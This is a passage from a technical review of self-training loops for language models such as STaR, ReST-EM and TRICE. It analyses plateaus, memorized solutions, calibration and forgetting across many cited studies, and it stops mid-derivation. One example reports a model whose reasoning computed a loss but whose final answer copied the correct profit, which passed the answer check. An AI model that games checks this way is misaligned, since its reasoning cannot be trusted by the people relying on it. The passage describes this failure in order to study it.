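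Koh and colleagues followed individual problems through ten rounds of STaR on a set of school science questions. The loop trained on some hard problems only once or twice, and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance lasted, and on average over six datasets, 72% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, while 91% of those in the most-trained quarter were still in theirs.

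AdaSTaR replaces the random choice of problems with a queue. The problems the model attempted least recently come first, and ties go to the problem with the lowest success rate on its last attempt. A second rule keeps weak models from getting too many hard problems. If the model attempts $m$ problems in a round and its training accuracy is $\alpha$, only the first $m\alpha^2$ of them move to the back of the queue. At 50% accuracy, 100 out of 400 problems move back, and the other 300, including many easier ones, soon come up again. At 90%, 324 out of 400 move back.

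AdaSTaR had the best test accuracy on all six datasets, though it tied with other methods on GSM8K. Making better use of the same problems reduced computation by 59% on average compared with the most accurate competing method. It also raised the plateau a little, with accuracy zero to 4 points higher than that of the STaR version Koh and colleagues built AdaSTaR on.

More balanced data was not enough by itself. Without the second rule, AdaSTaR spread its training about as evenly over the problems, but its average accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 75.9% for the STaR version and 77.8% for full AdaSTaR. Nearly all of the gap with STaR comes from one dataset of questions about cause and effect, where accuracy was 52.4% compared with STaR's 94.2%. On the other five datasets, AdaSTaR without the second rule was on average less than a point below STaR. Koh and colleagues attribute the harm to flawed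 reasoning, which is more common in accepted solutions to hard problems. Pushing for newly solved problems can therefore lower the quality of the solutions the model trains on.

Another approach is to make the model's samples more varied, as in B-STaR, which also trains a separate model to judge individual reasoning steps. Koh and colleagues ran it without that judge, checking only final answers. On the datasets of science, common-sense and cause-and-effect questions, its scores peaked after two to four rounds and stayed below plain STaR's each time. They warn that the complete method, with the judge, might do much better.

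### Adding problems to the pool

If a loop stops because it has used up its problems, new problems should restart it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in a different kind of training in *RemoteZero*. Their model receives an aerial image and a request, such as finding a good place to resettle earthquake victims, and draws a box around a suitable region. A frozen copy of the previous round's model then judges, without human labels, whether the part of the image inside the box fits the request. An online reinforcement learning algorithm trains the model on those judgements, with a penalty for very large boxes.

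Yao and colleagues repeated this for six rounds on a fixed set of requests from the EarthReason dataset. Test accuracy, the share of boxes that matched the human-marked region closely enough, rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the last round added only half a point. In a second experiment, they doubled the accumulated training data at each stage, and accuracy kept rising substantially in the later stages. They conclude that the plateau came mainly from the limited supply of data.

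The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it seems to. The growing pool was simulated with requests from EarthReason, the same dataset as before. A run that starts with a small part of a dataset and keeps doubling that part should improve as it approaches the full size, even if it would level off at the same point as the first run. A more direct test would give the model requests from outside the original pool after its sixth round. The result is also not direct evidence about loops with an answer key, because the judge in RemoteZero changes along with the model.

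The dataset-size experiment with ReST-EM gives some support for this in answer-key loops, since larger subsets of MATH generally produced larger gains in a single round. But new problems need reliable answers, which can be hard to get. Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned models to write new solutions in the style of GSM8K and then to write a question for each. They had a third model attempt every question 20 times and kept the questions on which it reached the intended answer about half the time, to avoid any that were too easy or too hard.

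Training on these questions together with the original data lowered accuracy from 41% to 38%, and a looser selection lowered it to 34%. Many of the questions made no sense. In one, 100 musicians go on a skiing trip, 40% of them beginners, 30% intermediate and 50% advanced, and the intended answer is that 120 people went. The model that checked the questions gave the same wrong answer 47% of the time, which put this question in the middle of the range the researchers were looking for. They think the models made the same mistakes because their training data was similar.

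Formal mathematics avoids part of this difficulty. STP, a theorem prover by Dong and Ma (2025), generates new conjectures and tries to prove them. Trying to prove a false conjecture wastes effort, but a sound proof checker will not accept a proof of it. The conjectures may still be trivial or useless, so adding more does not by itself keep a model improving.

### The gap between generating and verifying

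Song and colleagues offer a different explanation for the plateau in loops where the model checks its own work. They locate the limit in the model's ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Write $J(f)$ for the average accuracy of a model $f$, and $f[w]$ for the same model after its own judgements have reweighted its answers. The generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f).$$

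Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its checks keep 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Right answers then make up 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16), or 75%, of the kept answers, a gap of 15 points over the model's original accuracy. If the checks kept 80% of both kinds, the share would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero. Training on the kept answers would then provide no signal for improving the model, however many problems remained unsolved.

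Song and colleagues measured the gap on the GSM8K and MATH test questions by sampling 128 answers to each and having the model rate every answer once. For the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for a rating, so they could not improve themselves even though they answered some questions correctly. When larger models repeated the cycle, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, and the number of rounds did not depend on how capable the model was. The answers also became less varied.

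Filtering with an answer key, by contrast, keeps every correct final answer and no wrong ones. On a problem with solve rate $s$, it raises accuracy from $s$ to 1, so the gap is $1 - s$. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the room left for improvement. With a perfect check, the relative gap is $(1-s)/(1-s) = 1$ for every problem the model solves only some of the time, so a loop that uses one cannot stall because verification gets worse.

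The Llama-2 results support this. When the smaller model levelled off after starting from a fine-tuned checkpoint, it solved 48% of the test problems with one greedy attempt and 80% within 96 attempts. For about a third of the test problems, an answer key could therefore have picked out a correct solution that the greedy attempt missed. But those problems were not in the training set, and more training on the solutions already in the data no longer improved the model's performance on them. A shortage of newly solved training problems therefore explains only part of the plateau.

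RemoteZero could fit either explanation. Its judge is the model itself, so the gap might have closed by the sixth round, and when the data grew, the judge's score rose along with accuracy. Yao and colleagues start from the premise that their initial model was better at judging regions than at finding them, citing scores of 67% and 44%. But the 67% is the judge's average probability of "yes" on correct regions, so a judge that always answered yes would score 100%. Their later checks are more convincing because the judge rated boxes in the wrong place much lower.

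Changing the judge and the pool one at a time would separate the explanations. EarthReason includes human-marked regions, so the sixth-round model could continue training on the same requests with those regions as the answer key. If accuracy then rose well past 71.3%, the judge had been limiting it. The pool was the limit if accuracy instead stayed flat but rose when the model trained on new requests with the old judge.

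## How repeated training on the same problems leads to overfitting

As fewer new problems enter the data, each round trains mostly on problems the model can already solve. The questions stay the same, and the new solutions tend to differ less and less from the old ones. In the pencil problem, a first-round model might reach 10 by adding the boxes, by multiplying, or by counting pencils one at a time. After fine-tuning on ten of those solutions, it will probably use a method less often if it was missing from all ten.

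A simplified calculation shows how quickly variety can disappear. Suppose that after each round the model uses the methods in its $N$ accepted solutions to a problem in exactly the proportions in which they occurred. Let $H_t$ be the chance that two solutions sampled after round $t$ use different methods. Two new solutions have a one-in-$N$ chance of copying the same accepted solution, so on average

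$$H_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)H_t.$$

With ten accepted solutions per problem, $H$ falls by 10% a round and by 41% over five rounds. With one solution per problem, as in STaR, it falls to zero immediately. Real models also pick up methods from other problems, which adds variety. In Havrilla and colleagues' Llama-2 runs, the variety of calculations grew for two rounds and then levelled off.

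### Answers, solutions and easy problems

A model that memorizes answers links a question to its final number or letter, regardless of the reasoning it writes in between. Its training score rises, but it would fail if someone changed the numbers in the question. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) shows what such output can look like, using an auxiliary model that was given the correct answers. On a problem about renovating and selling a house, the model calculated a loss of 10,000 dollars but gave a profit of 70,000 dollars as its final answer, which was correct. It copied the answer rather than recalling it from training, but a check of final answers would accept the solution in either case.

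A model that memorizes solutions reproduces their whole text. Memorization can be recognized by the very high probability the model assigns to the exact wording of the training solutions, and it makes the next round's samples repeat the last round's. The memorized solutions can be sound, so reading them for mistakes would not reveal the problem.

When easy problems are overweighted, training moves the model towards whatever their many accepted solutions have in common, such as short and direct reasoning. This may hurt performance on harder problems even if the model memorizes none of those solutions.

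### Memorized solutions in STaR

Phan and colleagues found memorized solutions when they compared STaR with their own method, TRICE. They used a medium-size PaLM 2 model on GSM8K and on Big-Bench Hard, which they count as 27 tasks, most with only 150 training questions. They trained a soft prompt, a sequence of adjustable vectors placed before each question, and left the model's weights unchanged.

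Their version of STaR ran for ten rounds. Each round collected one greedy solution per question and trained the soft prompt from scratch on the correct ones, for 40 steps in the first round and up to 200 in later ones. At the end of the last round, the average loss on a whole training solution was below 0.06 on every Big-Bench Hard task and below 0.01 on 19 of the 27. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that solution, so a loss of 0.06 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.06}$, or 94%, and a loss of 0.01 to 99%.

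When a model has memorized solutions to its training questions, greedy decoding almost certainly produces the same solutions again, so the next round trains on the same texts. Starting each round from scratch did not help, because the memorization carried over through the solutions. Further training on the same questions does not help either because, as Phan and colleagues point out, a model that has memorized a correct solution to every question already has a perfect training score.

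In practice, STaR did not find a solution for every question. It ended with correct solutions for 91.6% of the training questions in Big-Bench Hard and 80.2% in GSM8K, which left out about 1,480 of the 7,473 GSM8K questions. Phan and colleagues explain this with the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters $\theta$ raises a quantity fastest. If $s_\theta(x)$ is the solve rate on question $x$, then

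$$\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(x) = s_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log s_\theta(x).$$

The TRICE paper treats STaR as an approximate attempt to raise the average solve rate. That objective multiplies each question's contribution to the gradient by its solve rate, $s_\theta(x)$, so, other things equal, a question with a solve rate of 2% counts a fortieth as much as one with a solve rate of 80%. TRICE instead aims to raise the average *logarithm* of the solve rate, which removes this factor.

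TRICE stores one solution per question, and the current model attempts the question again each time it comes up. A correct attempt replaces the stored solution. After a failed attempt, the model trains on the stored solution if that one is correct. A refined version also makes wrong attempts less likely. Easy questions get a new solution at almost every visit, but a question with a solve rate of 5% gets one only every 20 visits on average, so TRICE still repeats solutions on the hardest questions.

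| Training method | Solutions used | Big-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One greedy solution per question, collected once a round | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling at every step | Correct ones among four new samples | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, basic | Latest correct solution | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE, refined | Latest correct solution, and wrong attempts | 72.8% | 74.7% |

On GSM8K, rejection sampling and TRICE, which both kept resampling solutions, did far better than STaR, and rejection sampling beat TRICE. On Big-Bench Hard, rejection sampling was only 2.6 points ahead of STaR. Sampling new solutions evidently helped little on its own when a task had only 150 questions, and TRICE's gains must come partly from how it handles hard questions and wrong attempts.

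The GSM8K gap is weaker evidence of memorization than it looks. Phan and colleagues report the near-zero losses only for Big-Bench Hard. They trained the TRICE prompt for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, while their schedule for STaR allows at most 200 steps before the prompt is reset. If that schedule also applied to GSM8K, part of STaR's low score may come from too little training.

Their GSM8K experiments with human-written solutions show overfitting to fixed texts more plainly. With one solution per question, the model overfitted badly unless they stopped training after 1,000 steps, or about 17 passes through the data. TRICE visited each question about 86 times without such a cut-off and scored 16 points higher. The two runs differed in who wrote the solutions and in how often the solutions changed.

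### Repeated texts or repeated problems?

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) separated the effect of seeing the same text again from the effect of having few problems by changing one and holding the other fixed. The experiment used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model that already solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh trained three copies of the model on correct solutions it had written to other competition problems. Each copy had 140 updates of 32 examples.

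- The *drilled* model trained on 579 solutions, one per problem, and saw each about 7.7 times.
- The *once-trained* model trained on 4,480 different solutions and saw each once.
- The *fresh-solution* model visited the drilled model's problems in the same order and equally often, but each visit used a different solution from a stock of eight per problem.

Sheikh then trained each copy on tasks other than solving mathematics problems. One version was a single pass over 8,544 everyday instructions at the original learning rate (the size of each update). Two harsher versions used 20 updates at three times that rate, either on the same kind of instructions or on puzzles with answers but no reasoning. The scores are for 221 held-out problems, with the model forced to begin its answer by reasoning.

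| Model | Before the later stage | One pass of instructions | Harsh, instructions | Harsh, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The fresh-solution model trained on as few problems as the drilled model but was not harmed, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The number of repeats also mattered, since a copy of the drilled model saved after 3.3 passes lost little in either harsh stage. Sheikh repeated the experiment twice with new sets of drilled problems. The drilled model lost more both times, but its extra loss under harsh instruction training ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across the different sets.

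The base model wrote all the solutions in this study before training began, so the study did not test multiple rounds of expert iteration. In a real loop, the second round's solutions come from a model that has already trained on the first round's, so the new solutions will probably resemble the old ones. The fresh-solution model is therefore a favourable case. Its result shows that returning to the same problems can be harmless if the solutions really differ, but not how much they differ in practice.

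The damage may also stay hidden while a loop runs. The harsh instruction stage had opened a gap between the drilled and once-trained models, and five updates of ordinary reasoning training on new problems closed 98% of it. Sheikh concludes that the instruction stage suppressed the reasoning without erasing it. Another round of expert iteration is also reasoning training, so it could repair this kind of loss before anyone noticed, but a user who fine-tuned the finished model for another purpose would see the full loss.

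Repetition did lower ordinary held-out accuracy when the model had something new to learn. Sheikh trained the same three kinds of model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model solved only 0.2% of these problems. On held-out problems, the once-trained model reached 66.3% and the drilled one 37.9%, with the fresh-solution model in between. Both the small number of problems and the repeated texts seem to have lowered accuracy here.

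Training on repeated texts can make a model fragile long before it memorizes them. The mathematics model trained this way was still far from reciting its training data. Its loss was 0.277 per token, compared with 0.453 for the base model. At that rate, its loss on a 1,000-token solution would be about 277, whereas the STaR soft prompts had a loss below 0.06 for a whole solution.

Repetition may make the model too certain of its usual choices, but that alone does not seem to explain the damage. Sheikh trained another copy once each on solutions sampled at a lower temperature, which are closer to the model's most likely output. By Sheikh's measure, this copy moved three-quarters as far from the base model as the repeatedly trained copy did, and it was not fragile. Excess certainty could still be the cause if it does damage only above a threshold between the two copies' levels.

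Other evidence favours repetition, at least as measured by scores at the end of training. Sheikh cites work by Kopiczko and colleagues (2026) in which training many times on 400 long worked solutions produced a better model than training once on 128 times as many. The effect of repetition on the test score depends on what the model still has to learn.

### Five rounds on medical questions

In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a case where accuracy fell late in the loop. They ran STaR, ReST-EM and their own method, HSIR, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1. In each round of ReST-EM and HSIR, the model then wrote ten solutions to each of about 8,300 other questions, and the researchers used an answer key to pick out the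 correct ones.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 38.10% | 35.98% | 37.78% | 38.49% |
| ReST-EM | 38.10% | 41.63% | 42.81% | 45.48% |
| HSIR | 38.10% | 45.33% | 46.50% | 46.58% |

When Zhong and colleagues extended the experiment to five rounds, the accuracy of STaR and ReST-EM rose and then fell, while HSIR kept improving by smaller steps. They show the longer runs only as plotted curves. In the shorter runs, STaR and ReST-EM were both still improving in round three, and ReST-EM gained more in that round than in the one before. If the longer runs followed the same path, accuracy fell in round four or five, and an experiment that stopped after three rounds would have missed the decline.

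The test has 1,273 questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. HSIR's gain in round three was one question, so a plateau and a very slow improvement would look the same on this test.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fall "may be due to overfitting on easy-to-learn samples", and their results are consistent with this explanation. After one round, most accepted solutions were to easy questions, and even a 7-billion-parameter model had no correct solution for more than 500 questions. Across their models and tasks, the average number of training samples for ReST-EM also grew from 44,700 in round one to 53,600 in round three, so the models were solving their training questions more often. But they measured the imbalance between easy and hard questions only after round one. The same curves could also come from memorized solutions or, on four-option questions,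 from lucky guesses with bad reasoning.

HSIR's better result only partly supports their explanation, because the method changes two things. First, it adds solutions to hard questions by taking failed solutions, cutting each one at a step where the model had stated the right answer, and having the model finish from there. Second, it discards correct solutions whose reasoning is repetitive, using a score computed from the model's internal activity. In a single round on MedQA, the recovered solutions alone gave 44.46%, the filter alone 42.66% and both together 45.33%, against 41.63% for ReST-EM. Most of the gain came from the recovered solutions, as one would expect if hard questions were the bottleneck. Zhong and colleagues did not run the two parts separately for five rounds, so it is unclear which prevented the fall.

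### What restarting can and cannot fix

The argument for restarting each round from the base model is that it limits how often a model trains on the same question. Zhong and colleagues make three passes through the data in each round, and a question can have up to ten accepted solutions, so a model can train on an easy question 30 times in one round. Over five rounds, a model that continued from its predecessor could train on that question up to 150 times, compared with at most 30 for a model restarted from the base in any round.

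Restarting the model does not give it new solutions to train on. In Phan and colleagues' STaR runs, the model started from scratch ten times and still memorized one solution per question. Codey's performance on APPS also fell in the second round despite restarts. Zhong and colleagues describe restarting and adding seed data as their general procedure for supervised fine-tuning. If they followed it when they reran STaR and ReST-EM, neither measure prevented the later decline.

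Continuing from the previous round's model does not always cause a decline either. Zhong and colleagues also tried preference learning, which trains a model to favour its correct solutions over its incorrect ones, with each round continuing from the last. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MedQA, the choice of training solutions determined whether the score rose or fell. With ordinary data, it fell from 64.26% after round one to 63.24% and then 60.57%, below the starting score of 62.45%. With HSIR's data, it rose from 67.32% after round one to 68.58% and then 70.46%.

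Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, isolated the effect of the starting checkpoint. They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to write emails, abstracts, reviews and posts as a particular user would, and a larger model scored each text against what the user had actually written. One copy started from the base model, and the other from a checkpoint already fine-tuned on reasoning that the larger model had written after seeing the user's text. After one round of self-training, the copy that started from the fine-tuned checkpoint scored lower on all four tasks, reaching 96% of the other copy's score on average.

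Salemi and colleagues take this as evidence for starting afresh in every round. However, their comparison covers only one round, and the checkpoint had been trained on another model's reasoning, not on output from an earlier round of the loop. It was also not a strong starting point, averaging 0.391 against 0.398 for ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning, though that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment does show that earlier fine-tuning can hold a model back. The APPS comparison by Singh and colleagues is more relevant to the choice between restarting and continuing. In that comparison, restarting helped on HumanEval but not on APPS itself.

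### Seed data, caps and early stopping

Mixing in seed data means adding the original worked solutions to every round's training set, so that some of the data always comes from outside the model being trained. Zhong and colleagues do this with their 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, but only in combination with restarting. In the ReST-EM runs, seed data made up only about 2% of the training examples, so any protection would have to come from that small share.

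A small amount of old data can be enough in other circumstances. In a gentler later stage of 60 updates on instructions, Sheikh replaced 6.25% of each batch with texts from the model's reasoning training. The model trained repeatedly on the same problems then lost only 1.1 points more than the one trained only once, compared with 13.1 points more without the old texts. This experiment isolated the effect of mixing in old data, but it measured forgetting during unrelated training, whereas seed data in expert iteration is meant to keep the training solutions from narrowing over the rounds.

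Salemi and colleagues used ReST-EM's cap of ten solutions per problem but did not test it separately from the rest of the method, so its own effect remains unknown. When they increased the number of samples per prompt from 8 to 128, the average score rose and then fell, so too much sampling can lower scores even with a cap.

Zhong and colleagues come closer to testing caps with a single-round baseline that drew 30 samples per question from the initial model and kept every correct one. The baseline was trained on about 132,000 examples, against 53,600 for the third round of ReST-EM, and scored lower in all six combinations of model size and dataset. This is consistent with extra solutions to easy questions adding little. But the third-round solutions also came from a better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of solutions per question.

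A cap also treats near-copies as separate solutions, so if a model writes the same calculation ten times with small changes in wording, all ten can stay. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, which deals with repetition more directly, at least where solutions contain equations to compare.

Early stopping on a validation set can limit the length of fine-tuning within a round. ReST-EM used it this way, but its second round on APPS still made the model worse. Phan and colleagues shortened their training on human solutions because longer runs overfitted. This suggests that early stopping matters when texts repeat, though they give no scores for the longer runs.

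Scores on a validation set after each round can be used to choose the best model so far and decide when to stop. This would have preserved the best model from each of the STaR and ReST-EM runs on MedQA, provided the validation scores showed the same decline. Validation can't make a later round useful, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to overestimate the chosen model. If five equally good models had independent errors of 1.4 points each, the highest score would on average be about 1.6 points too high. The final score should therefore come from problems that weren't used to choose the model.

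Early stopping also misses any harm that does not show up in the validation score. Before the later training, Sheikh's drilled and once-trained models differed by less than a point on held-out problems, so a validation set of similar problems would have given no reason to reject the drilled model.

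## Losses that the main test score does not show

Some losses, like the fragility of Sheikh's drilled model, appear only when the model is trained further. Researchers can detect others as soon as a loop ends, if they measure more than pass@1 on the trained task. Those who have done so disagree about how much a model loses.

### Accuracy over repeated rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran loops with an answer key on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA (five-option questions about everyday knowledge) and MBPP (short Python exercises). In the first round, they trained each model on the dataset's own correct responses. In each later round, the previous round's model wrote 50 solutions per problem and was trained further on all the correct ones. The table gives accuracy after the first round and in the best later round.

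| Model | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 65.4% → 72.2% | 41.6% → 53.9% | 5.9% → 8.1% | 19.0% → 21.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.4% → 77.8% | 61.8% → 68.9% | 11.6% → 15.4% | 35.2% → 35.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.4% → 78.1% | 66.4% → 69.1% | 15.3% → 18.7% | 44.2% → 44.8% |

Scores generally levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds, counting the first. Each "best" score is the highest of several on the same test, so it slightly overstates the loop's benefit. On MBPP, which has 500 test problems, the two stronger models each solved only three more problems. Wu and colleagues also tried preference learning, alone and in alternation with supervised fine-tuning, and one of these two versions reached a higher peak in nine of the twelve cases.

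### Were the newly solved problems out of reach before?

Much of the gain in the ReST-EM and Llama-2 runs came on problems that the models could already solve given many attempts. Wu and colleagues checked whether the same was true of Mistral-7B. They took the test problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding and the first-round model did not, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. Its success rate rose quickly with the number of attempts and came close to 100%. They conclude that later rounds add hardly any new problem-solving ability and mostly improve the model's choice among answers it could already reach.

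This result means very little on CommonsenseQA. Random guessing among five options would find the right one at least once 97% of the time in 16 attempts, and almost always in 64. The results on GSM8K, MATH and MBPP are more informative, because random guesses rarely succeed there.

Even on those datasets, "already reachable" problems have a wide range of solve rates. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Raising that rate until the first attempt usually succeeds is a large improvement for anyone who asks only once.

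The test also leaves out problems that the later model no longer solves. At its best round on MBPP, Mistral-7B solved 179 problems, up from 176, so for each newly solved problem beyond three, it had stopped solving another. The test doesn't count problems that the later model can solve within 64 attempts and the first-round model can't, either. The pass@96 gains in Havrilla and colleagues' Llama-2 runs suggest that a modest number of such problems exist.

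Majority voting is another way to examine the same question. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on MATH with six models and compared each trained model with its base model on 500 test problems. The results for the three Qwen models follow.

| Model | One sample, before and after STaR | Majority of 30, before and after STaR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 29.6% → 37.2% | 39.6% → 48.8% |
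| Qwen-3-4B | 36.6% → 41.8% | 54.6% → 54.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 40.8% → 47.8% | 58.0% → 57.8% |

For the two larger Qwen models, the gain from STaR disappeared when the base model used majority voting, as expected if training had only made common answers more common. But the smallest model kept its whole gain, and PaLM 2-L kept most of its gain from ReST-EM. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the comparison could have missed a small remaining benefit for the larger Qwen models.

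Wu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's solutions, both correct and wrong, also became less varied over the rounds in wording, meaning and equations.

### From grade-school problems to competition algebra

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested each round's model on the algebra problems in MATH. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on algebra fell significantly over the rounds, while accuracy on GSM8K rose. Alternating supervised fine-tuning with preference learning also lowered algebra accuracy, but preference learning alone raised it. Wu and colleagues give the sizes of these changes only as plotted curves.

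They also measured how unevenly the model performed across levels:

$$\text{disparity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on level 1} - \text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}.$$

Disparity grew under all three methods. Wu and colleagues read this as a sign that the loops fit easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but disparity can also grow when the model improves on both. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on level 1 and from 10% to 11% on level 5, disparity grows from 0.75 to 0.78. In the supervised loop, where overall accuracy fell, the growing disparity does mean that accuracy on the hardest level fell relative to accuracy on the easiest.

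Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may limit transfer. But under preference learning alone, variety also shrank and transfer improved. Answer format could be part of the explanation. Solutions to GSM8K end in a plain number after a fixed marker, whereas the answer to an algebra problem may be a fraction or an expression. After several rounds of training on GSM8K, a model might solve an algebra problem correctly but write the answer in a form that the answer check rejects. The experiment doesn't distinguish these formatting errors from errors in the algebra itself.

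### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Yeom and colleagues asked each model whether its own answer was correct, and took the probability of "yes", relative to "yes" and "no" together, as its confidence. They then sorted the $N$ answers into bands $B_m$ of similar confidence and averaged the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

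Expected calibration error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Yeom and colleagues argue that STaR makes models overconfident because it trains them only on correct solutions, so they never learn what a wrong one looks like. Their method, EpiCaR, still trains the model on correct solutions, but also trains it to judge whether the answer in each sampled solution, including the failures, is correct, with "yes" or "no" as the label. The table shows results on MATH after three rounds.

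| Model | Accuracy: base, STaR, EpiCaR | ECE: base, STaR, EpiCaR | AUROC: base, STaR, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 3.5%, 3.3% | 0.841, 0.838, 0.871 | 0.525, 0.491, 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 7.4%, 8.6% | 0.376, 0.382, 0.108 | 0.555, 0.562, 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 13.5%, 14.4% | 0.496, 0.494, 0.415 | 0.544, 0.570, 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 38.2%, 42.3% | 0.101, 0.124, 0.297 | 0.408, 0.430, 0.637 |
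| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 43.2%, 43.5% | 0.093, 0.273, 0.137 | 0.676, 0.765, 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 49.5%, 49.8% | 0.196, 0.179, 0.131 | 0.727, 0.710, 0.797 |

STaR raised the calibration error sharply in one model, Qwen-3-4B, and changed it by less than 0.03 in the other five. AUROC improved in four of the six. The Llama models were already badly overconfident before any training. Yeom and colleagues write that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost", which is too strong a summary of these results.

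Even for Qwen-3-4B, the damage depends on the test. On GSM8K, STaR lowered the model's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099. The base model got 85% of those problems right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.15 of its error, and most of the rest must have come from underconfidence. STaR probably made the model more confident in general, which worsened its calibration on the hard test but improved it on GSM8K.

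EpiCaR had a lower calibration error than STaR on the four larger models and a higher one on the two smallest. The largest improvement was for Llama-3-3B, from 0.376 to 0.108, but that model solved only 8.6% of the problems, so giving every answer zero confidence would have produced a calibration error of 0.086. At such low accuracy, most of the training labels would have been "no", and the model may have simply learned to give every answer low confidence. Its AUROC was barely above chance, which is consistent with that explanation.

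The Qwen-3-8B result is better evidence, because both calibration error and AUROC improved on a model that was right about half the time. On GSM8K, however, EpiCaR raised the same model's calibration error from 0.215 to 0.364 while improving AUROC. EpiCaR seems to most reliably recover a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the model's confidence can still be far off on a new test.

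All these figures come from the end of the third round, so they can't show whether calibration worsens from round to round. Yeom and colleagues give the size of the MATH training set as 12,500 problems, which is the size of the whole dataset, including the test set. This is probably a reporting error, but if the model was trained on all 12,500, their MATH scores partly measure performance on training problems.

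### Forgetting, and whose samples the model learns from

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at unrelated ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than online reinforcement learning. Two groups studied why in 2025, and both traced the difference to on-policy data, meaning samples that the current model generates.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on one of three tasks: instruction following, MMLU exam questions, or arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average drop on other tasks, including MATH and two safety tests. One method was a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the initial model wrote five solutions per prompt and was then trained for two passes over the correct ones. The next table compares this method's drops, in percentage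 points, with those of GRPO, an online algorithm.

| Model and method | Trained on instructions | Trained on MMLU | Trained on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, one round | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one round | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A model can forget a great deal even when it trains only on its own correct solutions. But most of the forgetting disappeared when Chen and colleagues sampled new solutions at the start of every pass, which turns the single round into expert iteration. They tested this on two Qwen models, with instructions and MMLU as the training tasks. They ran the loop until the model was as accurate as one fine-tuned on a much larger model's solutions, and it forgot at most slightly more than a model trained with GRPO.

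If the damage from each round added up, the loop should have caused more forgetting than the single round. Both procedures begin with a pass over the initial model's solutions. Unless their learning-rate schedules differed, they were identical until the second pass, when the single round repeated those solutions and the loop used new ones. Sheikh's comparison of repeated and fresh solutions supports the same conclusion.

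The size of the drops in the table partly reflects the training settings. Chen and colleagues trained these two small models with a learning rate ten times the highest rate that Wu and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether online methods cause less forgetting because they also train on wrong answers. One of their methods samples from the current model and trains only on the correct solutions, which is expert iteration with rounds as short as a single update. On chemistry questions, it preserved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's other abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that trained on wrong answers but used a fixed set of outside solutions caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. Training on wrong answers therefore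 doesn't seem to be why online methods cause less forgetting.

Their explanation is that training on its own samples moves a model less. Suppose a model $p$ solves a problem at rate $s$, and let $p_c$ be its own distribution restricted to correct solutions. For any distribution $q$ that contains only correct solutions,

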